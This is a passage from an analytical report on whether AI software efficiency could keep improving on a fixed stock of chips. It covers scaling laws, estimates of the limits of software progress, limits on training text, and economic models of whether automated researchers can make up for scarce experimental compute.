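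Small models have also improved in other ways, and a16z says a major reason is that developers now train them on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends. In Epoch AI's data, Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters scored 45 on MMLU in July 2023, and its Llama 3.1 with 8 billion scored 71 a year later. It is unclear how much of that gain came from additional text, because Meta released a 405-billion-parameter model on the same day as the 8-billion one and could have used it as a teacher. Training a model of the same size on ten times as much text takes ten times the training compute, so a developer with a fixed stock of chips has to judge whether the model will write enough tokens to justify the extra training.

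Better training methods offer a more lasting gain. Under the Chinchilla rule, model size grows with the square root of training compute, so a method that reaches the same ability with a third of the compute allows a model that is √3, or about 1.7, times smaller and correspondingly cheaper to run. If training efficiency tripled every year, inference would become about 1.7 times cheaper a year, even without distillation. If it rose 1.57-fold a year, as Patel and Han measured in small models, the gain would be only 1.25-fold. Both gains are well below 3.2, and the other methods would have to make up the difference for as long as they lasted.

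Distillation does not always need a larger teacher model. Byrnes notes that a developer can have a model work on a problem at length, then train that model, or a smaller one, to reach the same answer more quickly. A project with frozen training compute could keep doing this, but the long reasoning would use chips that could otherwise run automated researchers.

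## How far away the ultimate limits might be

Software progress has to end somewhere, since no program could make a pocket calculator do the work of a top scientist. The effective limit is the point beyond which better software no longer raises performance appreciably on given hardware. Past rates of progress give little idea of how far away that limit is, and nobody has measured the distance. Researchers have instead compared AI training with human learning and studied how much a model can learn from a finite amount of text.

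### The estimate of 13 orders of magnitude

The best-known estimate comes from Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, a rough research note for Forethought. They begin with a person. A brain may do the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP per second, and 30 years last about 10^9 seconds, so a person can become an expert with about 10^24 FLOP. They compare this with a future model, which they call GPT-6. If training compute grew as much from GPT-4 to GPT-6 as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4, that model would take 10^29 FLOP. (This is a projection from February 2025 and does not describe the GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI later released.)

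If a FLOP is as useful in the model as in the brain, the model needs 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn. Software could then improve by at least 5 orders of magnitude (OOMs, or factors of ten). Human learning is far from perfect, so Davidson and colleagues add 4 to 12 OOMs for better data and algorithms than the brain's. The total is 9 to 17 OOMs, with a midpoint of 13.

The estimate has since come down. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) still gives 13 in its summary, but its main text adds 5 and 7 to get 12. In August 2025, Davidson and Houlden published a revised estimate in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*

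| | February 2025 | March 2025 (main text) | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the future model | 10^29 FLOP | 10^29 FLOP | 10^28 FLOP |
| Human lifetime learning | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Gap between the two | 5 OOMs | 5 OOMs | 4 OOMs (range 2–6) |
| Room beyond human learning | 4–12 OOMs | about 7 OOMs | 4–10 OOMs |
| Total | 9–17 OOMs, midpoint 13 | about 12 OOMs | 6–16 OOMs, midpoint 11 |

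The August version starts from a hypothetical system that could take over all AI research, and assumes that training it takes 10^28 FLOP, a tenth of what Epoch AI thought the largest developer could manage by 2030. The smaller starting figure removes one order of magnitude (OOM) from the gap. Davidson and Houlden also lowered the top of the range beyond human learning from 12 OOMs to 10, and neither change came from a new measurement.

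All these figures describe how much more capable a system could become with the same training compute, not how little compute could train a system of human ability. Cutting 10^29 FLOP by 13 OOMs would leave 10^16, which a chip capable of 10^15 FLOP per second performs in ten seconds. Davidson and Houlden agree that the limits on reducing compute are probably much closer. For a developer with a fixed stock of chips, the gain in capability matters more. A gain of 13 OOMs means a system as good as the old methods would have produced with ten trillion times as much compute.

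### The brain as a yardstick

The brain figure goes back to *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a study by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith for the funder then called Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods. The one he trusts most counts signals between neurons. A brain has about 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons, and each passes on perhaps 0.1 to 1 signals per second, for a total of 10^13 to 10^15 signals per second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 FLOP, the total is 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second.

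Over 30 years, this range becomes 10^22 to 10^26 FLOP. Human learning would then be 2 to 6 OOMs more efficient than a future model that takes 10^28 FLOP, which is the range that Davidson and Houlden use. But the other methods allow higher figures. Scaling up from artificial networks that imitate the retina gives 10^16 to 10^20 FLOP per second, though Carlsmith considers this weak evidence. He thinks 10^15 FLOP per second is more likely than not enough for a computer to match the brain, and gives less than a 10% chance that it would need more than 10^21. At 10^21, 30 years of learning would take 10^30 FLOP, and the brain would be less efficient than the future model.

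Carlsmith asked how much computation would be enough to match the brain, not the least that could do so. His shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), compares this to counting the bricks in an old bridge. That many bricks are enough for a bridge, but a better design might need far fewer. Similarly, software could be more efficient than the brain's. The estimate also doesn't show how to write software that matches the brain, and Carlsmith warns that creating the right software may be very hard.

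A brain operation and a chip operation may also differ in usefulness. Carlsmith's estimates assume a computer with enough memory and communication to use all of its arithmetic capacity, though they do not require the brain to perform anything like a FLOP. Brains keep long-term memory and computation in the same place, whereas chips have to move data between memory and processing units. A method copied from the brain might therefore leave much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, and a developer with a fixed stock could not buy chips with a better balance of memory, communication and arithmetic. Davidson and Houlden assume that a FLOP is equally useful in both brains and chips, partly to fit their definition of the future system, which replaces each human researcher with 30 copies that think 30 times as fast.

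A language model also learns something about nearly every field, while thirty years of learning make a person an expert in one or two. If one training run yields the knowledge of many specialists, comparing it with a single lifetime exaggerates how inefficient training is.

The figure of 10^24 FLOP also leaves out evolution, which is more like the research that discovers a training method than like a training run. If evolution did count as training, human learning would be much less efficient than it looks. But parents pass on only a genome, which holds about 10^9 bits, and a brain has at least 10^14 synapses. That is at most about one bit per 100,000 synapses, far too little to record the strength of each connection as a trained network records its parameters. A genome can hold a layout, some learning rules and some instincts.

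The estimate leaves out evolution's search for the brain's method. This does not change the limit, because a developer who already knew the method would not have to repeat the search. But the limit is harder to reach for a developer who did not know it and had to find it through experiments on the same fixed stock of chips. The estimate does not include the compute those experiments would use.

### Beyond human learning

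The larger part of the estimate concerns improvements on the brain. Davidson and Houlden list seven.

| Improvement on human learning | Possible gain | In OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| Much more data for a network of the brain's size | 10–100,000× | 1–5 |
| More of the learning time spent on relevant subjects | 3–10× | 0.5–1 |
| Better teaching material | 3–300× | 0.5–2.5 |
| Freedom from the brain's physical constraints | 3–100× | 0.5–2 |
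| Combining the traits that make some people more able than others | 3–10× | 0.5–1 |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3–30× | 0.5–1.5 |
| Faster and fuller communication between copies | 3–10× | 0.5–1 |
| Total | | 4–14 |

Signals travel slowly through the brain, and each synapse adjusts using only nearby activity, whereas AI training can calculate corrections for the whole network at once. But nobody has measured how much removing these physical constraints would help. Davidson and Houlden write "maybe" before several of the ranges, and say that the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork and remains a massive uncertainty. They thought 14 OOMs seemed extremely high and that they might have counted some gains twice, so they lowered the top of the range to 10, a figure that no calculation supports.

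Adding the OOMs also assumes that the gains multiply, but in the retraining experiments the combined gain from several design changes was well below the product of their separate gains. Davidson and Houlden mention another reason for doubt, the lack of any comparable gain in the past. The largest they cite is 2 OOMs in three years, for matching GPT-2. They answer that some of the seven improvements could exceed their upper estimates.

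The widest range in the list comes from applying the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter to the brain. If each synapse counts as a parameter and each second of life as one data point, a brain has 10^14 parameters and only 10^9 data points, so by this ratio it is far too large for its data. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a smaller network with more data could reach the same performance with 4 to 5 orders of magnitude less training compute.

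The size of this saving depends heavily on what counts as a data point. Applied to the brain's figures, the corrected Chinchilla formula (given below) yields a saving of about 50,000-fold. If one second of experience is worth 1,000 tokens, the saving drops to about 50-fold. A rate of 1,000 tokens per second is plausible, since the optic nerve alone has about a million fibres. Taken literally, the first calculation also implies that a network of 290 million parameters trained on 7 billion tokens could match a person. Larger language models fall far short of that, so the formula's constants cannot apply to brains unchanged.

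### The floor under text prediction

The Chinchilla formula also suggests a limit that has nothing to do with brains. It is the scaling law for loss from the first section, in DeepMind's notation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here E is the floor, known as the irreducible loss, and A is a constant. Both letters meant something different earlier. No model can predict all of a text, because the words so far do not fully determine what comes next.

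DeepMind's Chinchilla team published values for the constants in 2022, but *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) showed that those values fitted the data poorly. Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the coloured dots on a published chart and refitted the formula.

| Constant | DeepMind, 2022 | Corrected, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
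| A | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 |
| α | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| β | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

The original fitting program stopped too early because the team averaged the errors over the training runs instead of adding them up. The paper also rounded β to 0.28, which made the fit look even worse. The published constants give a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones give about 20, which is the ratio DeepMind used to train Chinchilla.

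A loss of 1.82 corresponds to the average uncertainty of a choice among six equally likely tokens. For the hypothetical developer's 100-day run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP, the corrected formula predicts a loss of about 1.867, only 0.05 above the floor. But nobody knows the floor that precisely. The correction alone moved it by 0.12. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) refitted 217 of the runs and obtained a floor of 1.89 to 1.91, which is higher than the loss predicted for the 100-day run. The floor also varies with the text and with how the model splits it into tokens, so a value from one collection of text does not apply to another.

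A lower limit on prediction loss does not set an upper limit on capability, because loss is an average over every token, including commas and common words, while a difficult task may depend on a few tokens that barely affect the average. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report that a change in training lowered the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters by less than 1%, from 3.347 to 3.317, while its score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, rose by 10.2 points. The score on SciQ, a science test, rose by only 2.2 points, and two of the eight measures did not improve, so loss and task scores are only loosely related.

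Much of the irreducible loss also comes from details that no useful task requires a model to predict, such as the name a novelist will choose for a character. Models can learn by methods other than text prediction. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing about 5 million games against itself, with the goal of winning rather than predicting human moves. Language models can likewise train on mathematics and programming tasks that a computer can check, and they can reason for longer before they answer. The irreducible loss therefore limits what a developer can gain from predicting a given body of text, but it does not determine what a model can learn in other ways.

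### Stretching a finite supply of text

The developer may run out of text well before reaching the floor. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP would train a model of 1.7 trillion parameters on about 34 trillion tokens. A thousand times as much compute would require about 32 times as many parameters and tokens. According to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025), the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year. At that rate, it would take more than a century to grow 32-fold.

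With fixed chips, whether the supply of text limits progress depends on the kind of software gain. A method that learns more from each token reduces the need for text, while one that only reduces the computation per token increases it, because the same chips can then process more text than the developer has. Training would then move from what *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) calls a compute-bound regime to a data-bound one.

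The simplest remedy is to train on the same text several times. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) summarises a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that about four passes do almost as well as fresh text. Worthwhile gains continued to about 16 passes and ended at about 40. Their formula, which *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) discusses, makes the value of each repetition decay exponentially:

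effective data = U × (1 + R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*)))

Here U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R* is a constant that researchers fit to experiments. If R* is 15, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text, 16 passes 10.5 times, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

Repeating the data too many times can make a model worse. Kim and colleagues gave models only 200 million tokens of web text and as much compute as they could use. With standard settings, the models started to memorise the text, and their loss on new text rose. Bryant points out in *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) that the Chinchilla formula cannot represent this, because it does not distinguish the total number of tokens a model has seen, including repeats, from the number of unique tokens available.

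Kim and colleagues prevented the memorising with weight decay, a penalty that keeps parameters small, at up to 30 times its usual strength. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. By extrapolating to an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, they estimated that this approach could match the standard recipe with 5.17 times less text. Averaging five real models of 1.4 billion parameters each reduced the text needed by a factor of 3.75. Tests with up to 1.6 billion tokens gave similar gains, but the hypothetical developer's run would use about 20,000 times more text than that.

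Synthetic text also helped. Kim and colleagues had a trained model write new text, then trained a fresh model of the same size on a mixture of the real and synthetic text. The new model did clearly better than the first. The synthetic text could not contain new facts about the world, because the first model had learned only from the original 200 million tokens, so the gain must have come from making better use of those tokens. Including real text is important because earlier studies found that training on models' own output can make later models worse. Synthetic data can therefore help developers get more out of a limited supply of text, but new information has to come from other sources, such as experiments, users or tasks with checkable answers.

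Most of these methods need less data but more compute. Training the five models took thousands of times as much compute as training one Chinchilla-sized model on a single pass through the same text. Xu and colleagues' change, which hides random words in a second copy of each passage, helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text, but it roughly doubles the work in each training step. A company that keeps adding chips may find such trades attractive, but with a fixed stock, the extra compute has to be taken from larger models, experiments or automated researchers.

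Some of the extra computation is only needed temporarily, because distillation can transfer most of the benefit to a smaller model. Kim and colleagues distilled eight models of 300 million parameters into one and kept 83% of the improvement. Combining models can also greatly reduce the amount of specialised data needed. When they continued training an existing model on mathematics, eight models that each used the same 4 billion tokens scored slightly higher together than a single model trained on 73 billion.

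### Finite machines and better chips

A machine's finite memory sets a more abstract limit. Suppose each of the 100,000 chips has 80 gigabytes. Together they hold 6.4 × 10^16 bits, so their memory can be in 2^(6.4 × 10^16) states. The chips can run only a finite number of programs from that memory, and one of them must be the best at any given task. Eth and Davidson use this argument to show that a limit exists, but it doesn't show how far away the limit is or whether anyone could find the best program. They suspect that the limit is far above human ability, because humans are presumably just the first species on Earth clever enough for science.

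Better chips are a separate source of progress, limited by physics. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit releases a minimum amount of heat, so one joule of energy allows at most about 3 × 10^20 erasures at room temperature. Davidson and colleagues assume about 10 erasures for each 8-bit FLOP, which gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, might exceed this limit. Current chips manage about 10^13 FLOP per joule, roughly 6 OOMs below the limit. Davidson and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the present kind of chip could gain about 2 of these OOMs. A developer with a fixed stock gets none of these improvements, because they require new chips. It can only make better use of the circuits it has, which offers a factor of 40 at most on the generous assumptions used earlier for faster code.

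### What 3, 6 and 13 orders of magnitude would mean

At Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain, the hypothetical developer's chips do as much useful arithmetic as 40,000 brains, and a 100-day run equals about 350 human lifetimes of learning. The stock would be ample if the developer's software could learn as efficiently as a person. With the methods Davidson and Houlden assume, it is 29 times too small to train their future system in 100 days. A 29-fold software gain would close the gap but use up about 1.5 of their 6 to 16 orders of magnitude.

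The table shows the effects of larger gains. The loss is calculated from the corrected Chinchilla formula, extended far beyond the models it describes. The last column assumes that progress continues at its historical rate for as long as necessary.

| Software gain | Effective compute of a 100-day run | Chips the old methods would need | Tokens the old methods would need | Predicted loss | Years at 2.7× a year |
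|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP | 100,000 | 3.4 × 10^13 | 1.867 | 0 |
| 3 OOMs | 3.5 × 10^29 FLOP | 100 million | 1.1 × 10^15 | 1.832 | 7 |
| 6 OOMs | 3.5 × 10^32 FLOP | 100 billion | 3.4 × 10^16 | 1.821 | 14 |
| 13 OOMs | 3.5 × 10^39 FLOP | 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^20 | 1.817 | 30 |

A gain of 3 OOMs would take the developer past both of Forethought's starting points, 10^28 and 10^29 FLOP. If those figures are right, the developer could then use its existing chips to train a system able to take over AI research. Human learning suggests that a gain of this size is possible if a brain does the equivalent of no more than about 10^16 FLOP per second. At the slower rate of 1.57 times a year that Patel and Han measured in small models, the gain would take 15 years instead of 7.

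At 6 OOMs, the developer would be about 100 times more efficient than human learning on the central figures, so the brain is no longer an example of such efficiency. The case for this much progress depends on at least some of Davidson and Houlden's seven improvements working, though better data and teaching material alone might supply the two OOMs beyond human learning.

About 9 of the 13 OOMs would lie beyond human learning, which is near the top of Davidson and Houlden's range. Forethought equates 12 or 13 OOMs with about four jumps as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, if capability keeps rising with effective compute as it has in recent years. How large the gain looks depends on the measure. The predicted loss would fall by less than 3%, while the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index would rise by about 195 points at the slope that Cunningham and colleagues estimated. Nobody could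 test these projections by giving the old methods that much compute, because that would take more than 100 million chips for every person on Earth and about three million times as much text as the original run.

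## Whether more researchers can make up for scarce experiments

However much software can improve, developers still have to find the improvements. Automated researchers could propose many ideas, but finding out which ones work requires training models, which takes chips. With a fixed stock of chips, the supply of experiments may therefore limit the pace of progress, no matter how many researchers there are.

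Ideas tend to get harder to find, so each further improvement is likely to take more experiments than the last. Once a developer is running experiments as well as its chips allow, its progress would therefore slow down.

### A ceiling on the pace of progress

Economists describe bottlenecks of this kind with the CES production function, whose initials stand for constant elasticity of substitution. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson applies it to AI research:

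Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for experiments and L is research labour, with each set to 1 at today's level. The weight α expresses how much compute matters relative to labour, and ρ expresses how easily one can replace the other. (L and α had other meanings in the scaling laws.)

Suppose α is 0.5, ρ is −0.2 and K stays at 1. L^ρ is then 1/L^0.2, which shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With unlimited labour, only the compute term remains:

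Y = 0.5^(1/−0.2) = 2^5 = 32

Even with an unlimited number of brilliant researchers, progress could become at most 32 times as fast as it is today. If ρ is −1, it could become at most twice as fast.

Economists usually report the elasticity of substitution, σ, which equals 1/(1 − ρ). It measures how strongly a cost-conscious company shifts from one input to the other when their relative price changes. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and adding labour can raise output only up to a ceiling. Above 1, they are substitutes and there is no ceiling. At exactly 1, each addition of labour still raises output, but by less than the one before.

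| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the labour | Pace with 900 times the labour | Pace with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3.2× | 30× | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0× | 17× | 1,024× |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8× | 10× | 32× |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4× | 4.8× | 5.7× |
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 2× |

A small change in ρ changes the ceiling enormously but hardly changes the effect of the first tenfold increase in labour. Observing a company that has only doubled its staff would therefore reveal little about the ceiling.

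If software now improves by a factor of 2.7 a year, one year at 32 times that pace would improve it by nearly 14 orders of magnitude, provided that ideas got no harder to find. The best-known estimate of the total room for improvement is 13 orders of magnitude. One year at twice today's pace would improve software by a factor of about 7.

The ceiling also depends on the weight α. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that leading companies spend about two-thirds of their research budgets on compute. In a competitive market, that share would equal α. At ρ = −0.2, raising α from one-half to two-thirds lowers the ceiling from 32 to 7.6.

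### What four companies' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to estimate σ for AI research itself. They used 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

Their method relies on the fact that computation became much cheaper over the decade while wages did not. If companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs, their research compute K, staff H, wage w and price of computation r should satisfy

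ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

The more compute per employee rises as compute gets cheaper, the higher σ must be. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. That would make labour and compute close substitutes, so a fixed stock of compute would put no ceiling on the progress that more labour could produce.

They then replaced raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, meaning experiments close in size to its largest training runs. They measured this number by dividing research compute by training compute, adjusting for how much researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10 (standard error 0.18). The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of experiments grows too.

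A simplified example shows how the same history can support both conclusions. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and companies respond by using a hundred times as much of it per researcher. This strong shift towards the cheaper input implies that σ is 2. But if the largest training runs have also grown a hundredfold, each near-frontier experiment now costs ten times as much relative to wages, and companies still run the same number per researcher. They have not shifted away from the more expensive input, which implies that σ is 0.

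The data on research compute are the weakest. Whitfill and Wu relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. The number of near-frontier experiments is therefore constant in their data, although they wanted to study the scarcity of those experiments. If the true ratio was constant but not a third, σ would be unchanged, because the constant in the equation would absorb the difference. If the ratio drifted over the decade, both estimates could be wrong, and Whitfill and Wu warn that the one for near-frontier experiments could be badly wrong.

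The ratio for 2024 is in doubt. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and 10% for final training runs. The two sources may define training differently, since a company could count many experimental runs as training.

The other figures also involve guesswork. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and Whitfill and Wu pieced together many of the wages from job ads and salary websites. They report that their conclusions survived several checks, but one check weakens the case for substitution. When they calculated compute prices differently, the estimate for raw compute fell to 0.89. Because this is below 1, it implies a ceiling, at roughly 300 times today's pace.

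The data for raw compute are better, but Whitfill and Wu also give a reason to distrust the version that uses it. If raw compute were the right input, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed drastically. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called the findings inconclusive.

### Smaller experiments, better experiments and other ways round

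Before Whitfill and Wu's estimates, sceptics had to use values of ρ from other parts of the economy. Davidson gives a range of −1.2 to −0.15, which implies ceilings of about 2 to 100. A study of American manufacturing implies a ceiling of about 6. Epoch AI researchers had cited that study against the idea of a software intelligence explosion (self-sustaining acceleration without new hardware).

Davidson doubts that such figures apply to AI research. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas automation could raise research labour by several orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because companies gradually reorganise to make better use of whichever input is plentiful. Fast-thinking automated researchers might reorganise this way in days or weeks.

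The doubt about extrapolation makes a low ceiling less certain, though, without making a high one more likely. Reorganising research may also take experiments, since a new way of working could be worse. Davidson mentions, as a toy example, that enough AI systems could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, so labour could in principle replace compute entirely. This wouldn't help a developer with a fixed stock of chips, because its automated researchers run on those same chips and would do the arithmetic far more slowly than the chips could do it directly.

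A more practical reply is that researchers need compute only to run experiments. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given ability. The developer can then run more experiments and more AI researchers, so both inputs to research grow while the stock of chips stays fixed.

Better software allows more useful experiments on the same chips only if experiments at a fixed level of ability remain informative. If experiments have to keep up with the best model, their number doesn't increase, because the developer will use the same efficiency gain to build a stronger model, and the experiments will have to be stronger too. This is why efficiency cancels out in Whitfill and Wu's formula.

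Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He also argues that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years, because training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. Algorithmic progress did not slow, as it should have if such experiments were essential.

The historical argument is weaker than it looks, because the retraining experiments showed that measured efficiency can keep rising with scale after invention has slowed. The leading companies may also have spent enough to keep running as many near-frontier experiments as before, even if the world as a whole could run fewer.

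Some methods that work better in small models keep their advantage in larger ones, and others lose it. In a guest essay for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson describes whether improvements transfer from small models to large ones as a crux of the debate.

A developer could also optimise for a smaller final run. Instead of three runs of 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, the hypothetical developer could complete 35 runs of 10^25. This would give up a factor of ten in training compute, equivalent to a little over two years of progress at 2.7 times a year. If research went several times faster at the smaller scale, the developer could soon make up the loss, provided that its discoveries still worked at the larger scale.

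Researchers can also get more from the same chips by choosing and designing experiments better. In the CES function, this raises K. If careful planning made every experiment three times as informative, the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 would rise from 32 to 96. *PrimeScientist* (2026) reports a small test of planning. An AI research system that used part of its inference budget for planning made 112 research attempts on six tasks, against 158 for another system, AutoResearch, with comparable or better results. Each of its attempts was therefore worth about 1.4 of AutoResearch's. A one-off gain of that size would raise the ceiling only modestly, and the planning also used chip time.

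There must be some limit to how far more researchers can make up for scarce experiments, because even a perfectly chosen experiment gives a noisy result, and researchers cannot know in advance which surprising ideas will work. But nobody has measured how far current practice is from that limit.

Davidson's last reply is that developers need only one route to better AI that avoids large experiments. They might improve the programs that surround a model or have models generate better training data. The CES function describes production in which the scarcest input limits output, whereas here the best available route could determine how fast AI improves. However, developers may exhaust these routes one by one until only those that need large experiments remain. Generating data also takes chip time, even if it takes few experiments.

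Davidson concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0, partly because he finds a ceiling below 10 implausible. That judgement rests on his own reasoning and on conversations with AI researchers, and he accepts that a sceptic could believe in a low ceiling. He expects the value of ρ within this range to make little difference in the early stages, when labour has grown by one to three orders of magnitude. But with a thousand times as much labour, the pace would be about 10 times today's at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times at ρ = 0. He gave a 10–40% chance of gaining at least five orders of magnitude of effective training compute in under a year without more hardware.

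### What researchers expected in 2024

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) draws on interviews in March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked each researcher to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that think 30 times as fast, which would make research labour 900 times as large.

The researchers thought that progress might become 2 to 20 times faster, but stressed that they were very unsure. Most said the main constraint was the time needed to run experiments. One said that a shortage of chips was already delaying experiments, so extra labour would not speed up progress enormously.

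They expected small experiments to benefit most, because writing the code often takes longer than running it. Large experiments would gain less, since researchers usually fix most of the bugs in smaller runs first. One researcher warned that many small tests would have limited value if the results did not carry over to larger models. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 but might not improve GPT-2.

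They disagreed most about experiment design. One thought many people were already good at choosing experiments, and that noise in the results limited how much better anyone could become. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so automated researchers could gain a lot by picking more of the best ones. The possible savings also looked large when "bug" was defined broadly enough to include well-run experiments that answered a misguided question.

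According to the table, 900 times the labour doubles the speed of progress if ρ is −1. For the same increase to speed up progress twentyfold, ρ would have to be about −0.07. The researchers' range is thus consistent with a ceiling on the speedup just above 2 or one in the tens of thousands.

The interviews also assumed more compute than a fixed stock would provide. Forethought told the researchers to assume that compute would keep growing at its recent rate and that the company had enough extra chips to run all the copies. A developer with a fixed stock would have to take those chips from experiments and decide how best to divide them. Forethought found the five researchers through its own professional networks and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. The interviews also took place before AI systems wrote most of the code at leading companies.

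### Slow, ordinary and automated companies

One way to approach the same question is a thought experiment that compares three companies using the same total amount of chip time. This avoids having to imagine superhuman researchers directly.

| | Slow company | Ordinary company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers and engineers | 800, none better than the industry's median | 4,000, of mixed ability | 200,000, all as good as the world's best 100 |
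| Working time | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total chip time | About 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years | 10 million chip-years |

The 50 years represent one year's work by AI systems that think 50 times as fast as people. Most readers will expect the slow company to achieve far less in its week than the ordinary company does in its year, even with the same compute. Suppose it achieves a tenth as much, so that going from the slow company to the ordinary one multiplies progress by ten. The step from the ordinary company to the automated one is at least as large, so it should multiply progress by about ten again, and perhaps by twenty.

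The argument assumes that adding labour helps about as much as removing it hurts, which is not true of complements under the CES function. The slow company has about 1/250 of the ordinary company's labour, and the automated company has 2,500 times as much, ignoring differences in ability. If ρ is −0.4, the slow company makes only 2% of the ordinary company's progress, but the automated company makes just 5 times as much. If ρ is 0, the figures are 6% and 50 times. The slow company would be hopelessly slow with either value of ρ, so imagining it doesn't settle whether a ceiling exists.

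Supporters ask why the returns to labour should begin to disappear at exactly the level of today's researchers. Slower and less able aliens with the same chips could have centred the same curve on their own level and concluded that researchers like ours would barely outperform them. But the aliens would probably have more chips than they could keep busy with useful experiments, whereas today's companies pay heavily for both talent and chips, and their researchers want more compute. This is some evidence that today's research is closer to a compute bottleneck than the aliens' would be, but it doesn't show how close.

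The comparison may also overstate the slow company's disadvantage. Current methods suit the current ratio of people to chips, and a company that had always had few people and abundant chips would have automated much more of its experimentation. That would reduce its disadvantage, and therefore the gain one infers for the automated company.

Duplicated work is another problem. A thousand research groups working in parallel may keep finding the same twenty ideas. If output grows with the number of researchers to the power of 0.4, which is a pessimistic assumption, 50 times as many researchers produce only about 5 times as much. The automated company would still benefit from faster and more able researchers, and it might coordinate them better than a human company could.

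### The trial that would settle it

Ho and Whitfill argue that further modelling of the existing data will achieve little, and that researchers should run experiments on research itself. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each researcher improves the software. They also propose testing how well methods developed in small training runs work in large ones.

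To estimate ρ, such a trial would have to vary labour as well as compute. Some teams would get ordinary amounts of both, some would get ten times the labour, some ten times the compute, and some ten times both. The organisers would then compare the benefit of extra labour with and without the extra compute. With equal weights, the CES function predicts these gains:

| ρ | Gain from 10 times the labour, ordinary compute | Gain from 10 times the labour, 10 times the compute |
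|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (close substitutes) | 4.6× | 2.2× |
| 0 | 3.2× | 3.2× |
| −0.4 | 2.4× | 4.1× |
| −1 | 1.8× | 5.5× |

If labour became much more valuable when compute was plentiful, the two would be complements. Research results are erratic, so the trial would need many teams, which automated researchers would make much cheaper to assemble. The organisers would also have to test the methods the teams found in larger runs, because they would overestimate what labour can do if they counted methods that save compute only in small models. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that testing methods at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which few organisations can afford. Even then, the organisers would have to extrapolate from tenfold differences in the trial to estimate the effect of a thousandfold increase.

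Whitfill and Wu wrote in 2025 that they planned randomised trials to measure σ. Nobody appears to have published such a trial by early October 2026, but several projects have built parts of what one would need. *RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment that counts an AI research agent's data generation, model training and evaluation against a total budget. Its users can change that budget while holding everything else fixed, as the compute half of the trial would require.

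*TasteVal* (2026) instead fixes the compute and compares how well AI systems and human experts choose experiments. Each participant gets 40 hours on one H100 and decides what to test, while a separate AI agent writes and runs the code. Because the budget is the same for all, differences in results should mainly reflect how well participants choose and interpret experiments. This could show how much more a small amount of compute can achieve with better judgement, but not whether that benefit grows or shrinks when compute is plentiful.

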